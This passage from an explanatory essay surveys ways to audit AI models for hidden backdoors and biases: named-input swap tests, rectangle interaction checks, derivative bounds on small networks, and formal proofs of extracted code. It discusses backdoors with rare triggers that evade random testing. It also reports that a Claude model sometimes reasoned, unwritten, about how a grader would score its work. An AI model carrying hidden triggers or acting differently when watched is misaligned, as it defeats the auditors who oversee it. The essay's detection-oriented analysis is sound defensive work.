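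The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues require the correct answers to have a simple structure, whatever the structure of the model. They apply when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few large Fourier coefficients, such as a shallow decision tree. They use only queries to the model, so a dishonest developer can't defeat them by hiding the backdoor in the weights. But nobody has shown that the correct answers to general questions in natural language have any such structure.

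### Checking a named split

Auditors often know in advance which inputs should not matter, and in those cases they don't need to search for structure. To check that a loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's name, they can take real applications, change only the name, and compare the decisions. If the decision stays the same for all of 3,000 randomly chosen applications, they can be 95 percent confident that changing the name this way would change the decision in fewer than about one application in 1,000. This takes 6,000 runs, however many other inputs there are.

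Anthropic already runs a check of this kind, testing whether a Claude model rates a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a measurable preference for its own family. A developer can respond to such a result by, for instance, choosing a different model as a judge.

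Averaging the changes can also hide an effect. If changing a name raises half the loan scores by 2 points and lowers the other half by 2, the average change is zero. Averaging the squared changes avoids this cancellation. For randomly drawn names, half of that average is the variance due to the name, including its interactions with other inputs (the unscaled total Sobol index).

Sometimes an input should matter, but only in a limited way. Consider made-up danger ratings for two requests from two kinds of user.

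| User | Harmless request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about themselves | 1 | 8 |
| Claims to be a doctor | 1 | 3 |

The rectangle check gives 3 − 1 − 8 + 1 = −5. The claim lowers the rating only for the dangerous request, the pattern an auditor would want to investigate. Four runs are enough to find it for this pair of requests.

A named check covers only the inputs it names. A loan model may ignore names but still respond to an address that reveals similar information. The check can also miss rare triggers, so the dishonest company's loan model would pass a random name test. Some important comparisons are also hard to set up, such as whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. *Section 4a* reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes reasoned, without writing it down, about how a grader would score its work. Removing the obvious signs of a test doesn't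 guarantee that the model treats the situation as real.

### Small components

Trees are more practical for the smaller programs around a language model, such as a small network that combines several risk scores to decide whether to block a request. With six scores and ten settings of each, there are a million combinations. A computer that runs the network a million times per second can test them all in about a second, so the auditor doesn't need a tree to cover them, though a tree could still show how the scores combine. With twelve scores, testing every combination would take about 12 days. If the function has an exact binary tree, testing the tree's 11 junctions takes only 1,100 tests.

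For a small, smooth network, auditors can also prove that a split is nearly exact. The mismatch in a rectangle check equals the mixed second derivative added up over the rectangle. Suppose six scores between 0 and 1 form two groups of three, and each of the nine mixed derivatives between the groups never exceeds 0.01 in size. Then no rectangle, tested or not, can have a mismatch above 9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

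A computer can establish such a limit by using the weights to bound the derivatives over whole boxes of inputs instead of calculating them at single points. Dividing each score's range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six scores, which is manageable, but 10^20 for twenty. The bounds may also be too loose to be useful. Where the method works, though, the limit holds for every input in the boxes, including any trigger that tests at single points would miss.

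### From networks to proofs

A simpler program that replaces a large model may be easier to verify than the model itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using neural networks to discover how to do a task, then using AI to extract the algorithm, rewrite it as ordinary code, and produce a machine-checkable proof that the code meets a specification written by people. They wanted to verify the code instead of the model because they considered the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification.

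They argued that this need not sacrifice performance, because the advantage of networks lies in learning algorithms, not in running them. Finding a proof means searching through a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is quick. Dividing the problem makes the search much smaller. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two independent 20-step proofs have about two million in total. An exact separability tree would divide a function in this way.

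AI systems have since become good at writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The Rocq proof checker verified the results. The work took a few weeks.

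A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing with automatically generated inputs had missed.

Unlike samples, these proofs cover even inputs that only the holder of a secret key could construct, so they would rule out a crash hidden behind a digital signature. But they assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system, and they don't cover problems with multiple threads, dynamically linked code or faulty hardware. Proving that a library doesn't crash also doesn't show that its answers are correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the model of the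 system.

That difficulty is much greater for language models. A proof that the software running a language model never crashes could hold for both an honest model and a backdoored one, because the software treats the weights as data.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would verify more of the behavior if someone could extract the algorithm and specify what it should do. The proof would still apply only to the new code. That is enough if the code replaces the network, but an auditor of the existing network would also need to show that the code and the network agree on every input. The formulas that Tan and colleagues extracted did not meet this standard, because substituting them for layers of a language model made its predictions worse.

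Separability and symmetry are at least easy to specify. Nobody has an agreed formal definition of "the model never deceives anyone", but "changing the name never changes the score" is simply

f(name, rest) = f(name′, rest)

for every pair of names and every setting of the other inputs. Proving this for a language model would require reasoning about the effects of billions of weights, unless the developer removes the name before the model reads the application. Then the proof only has to cover the short program that removes it, although the rest of the application may still reveal who the applicant is.
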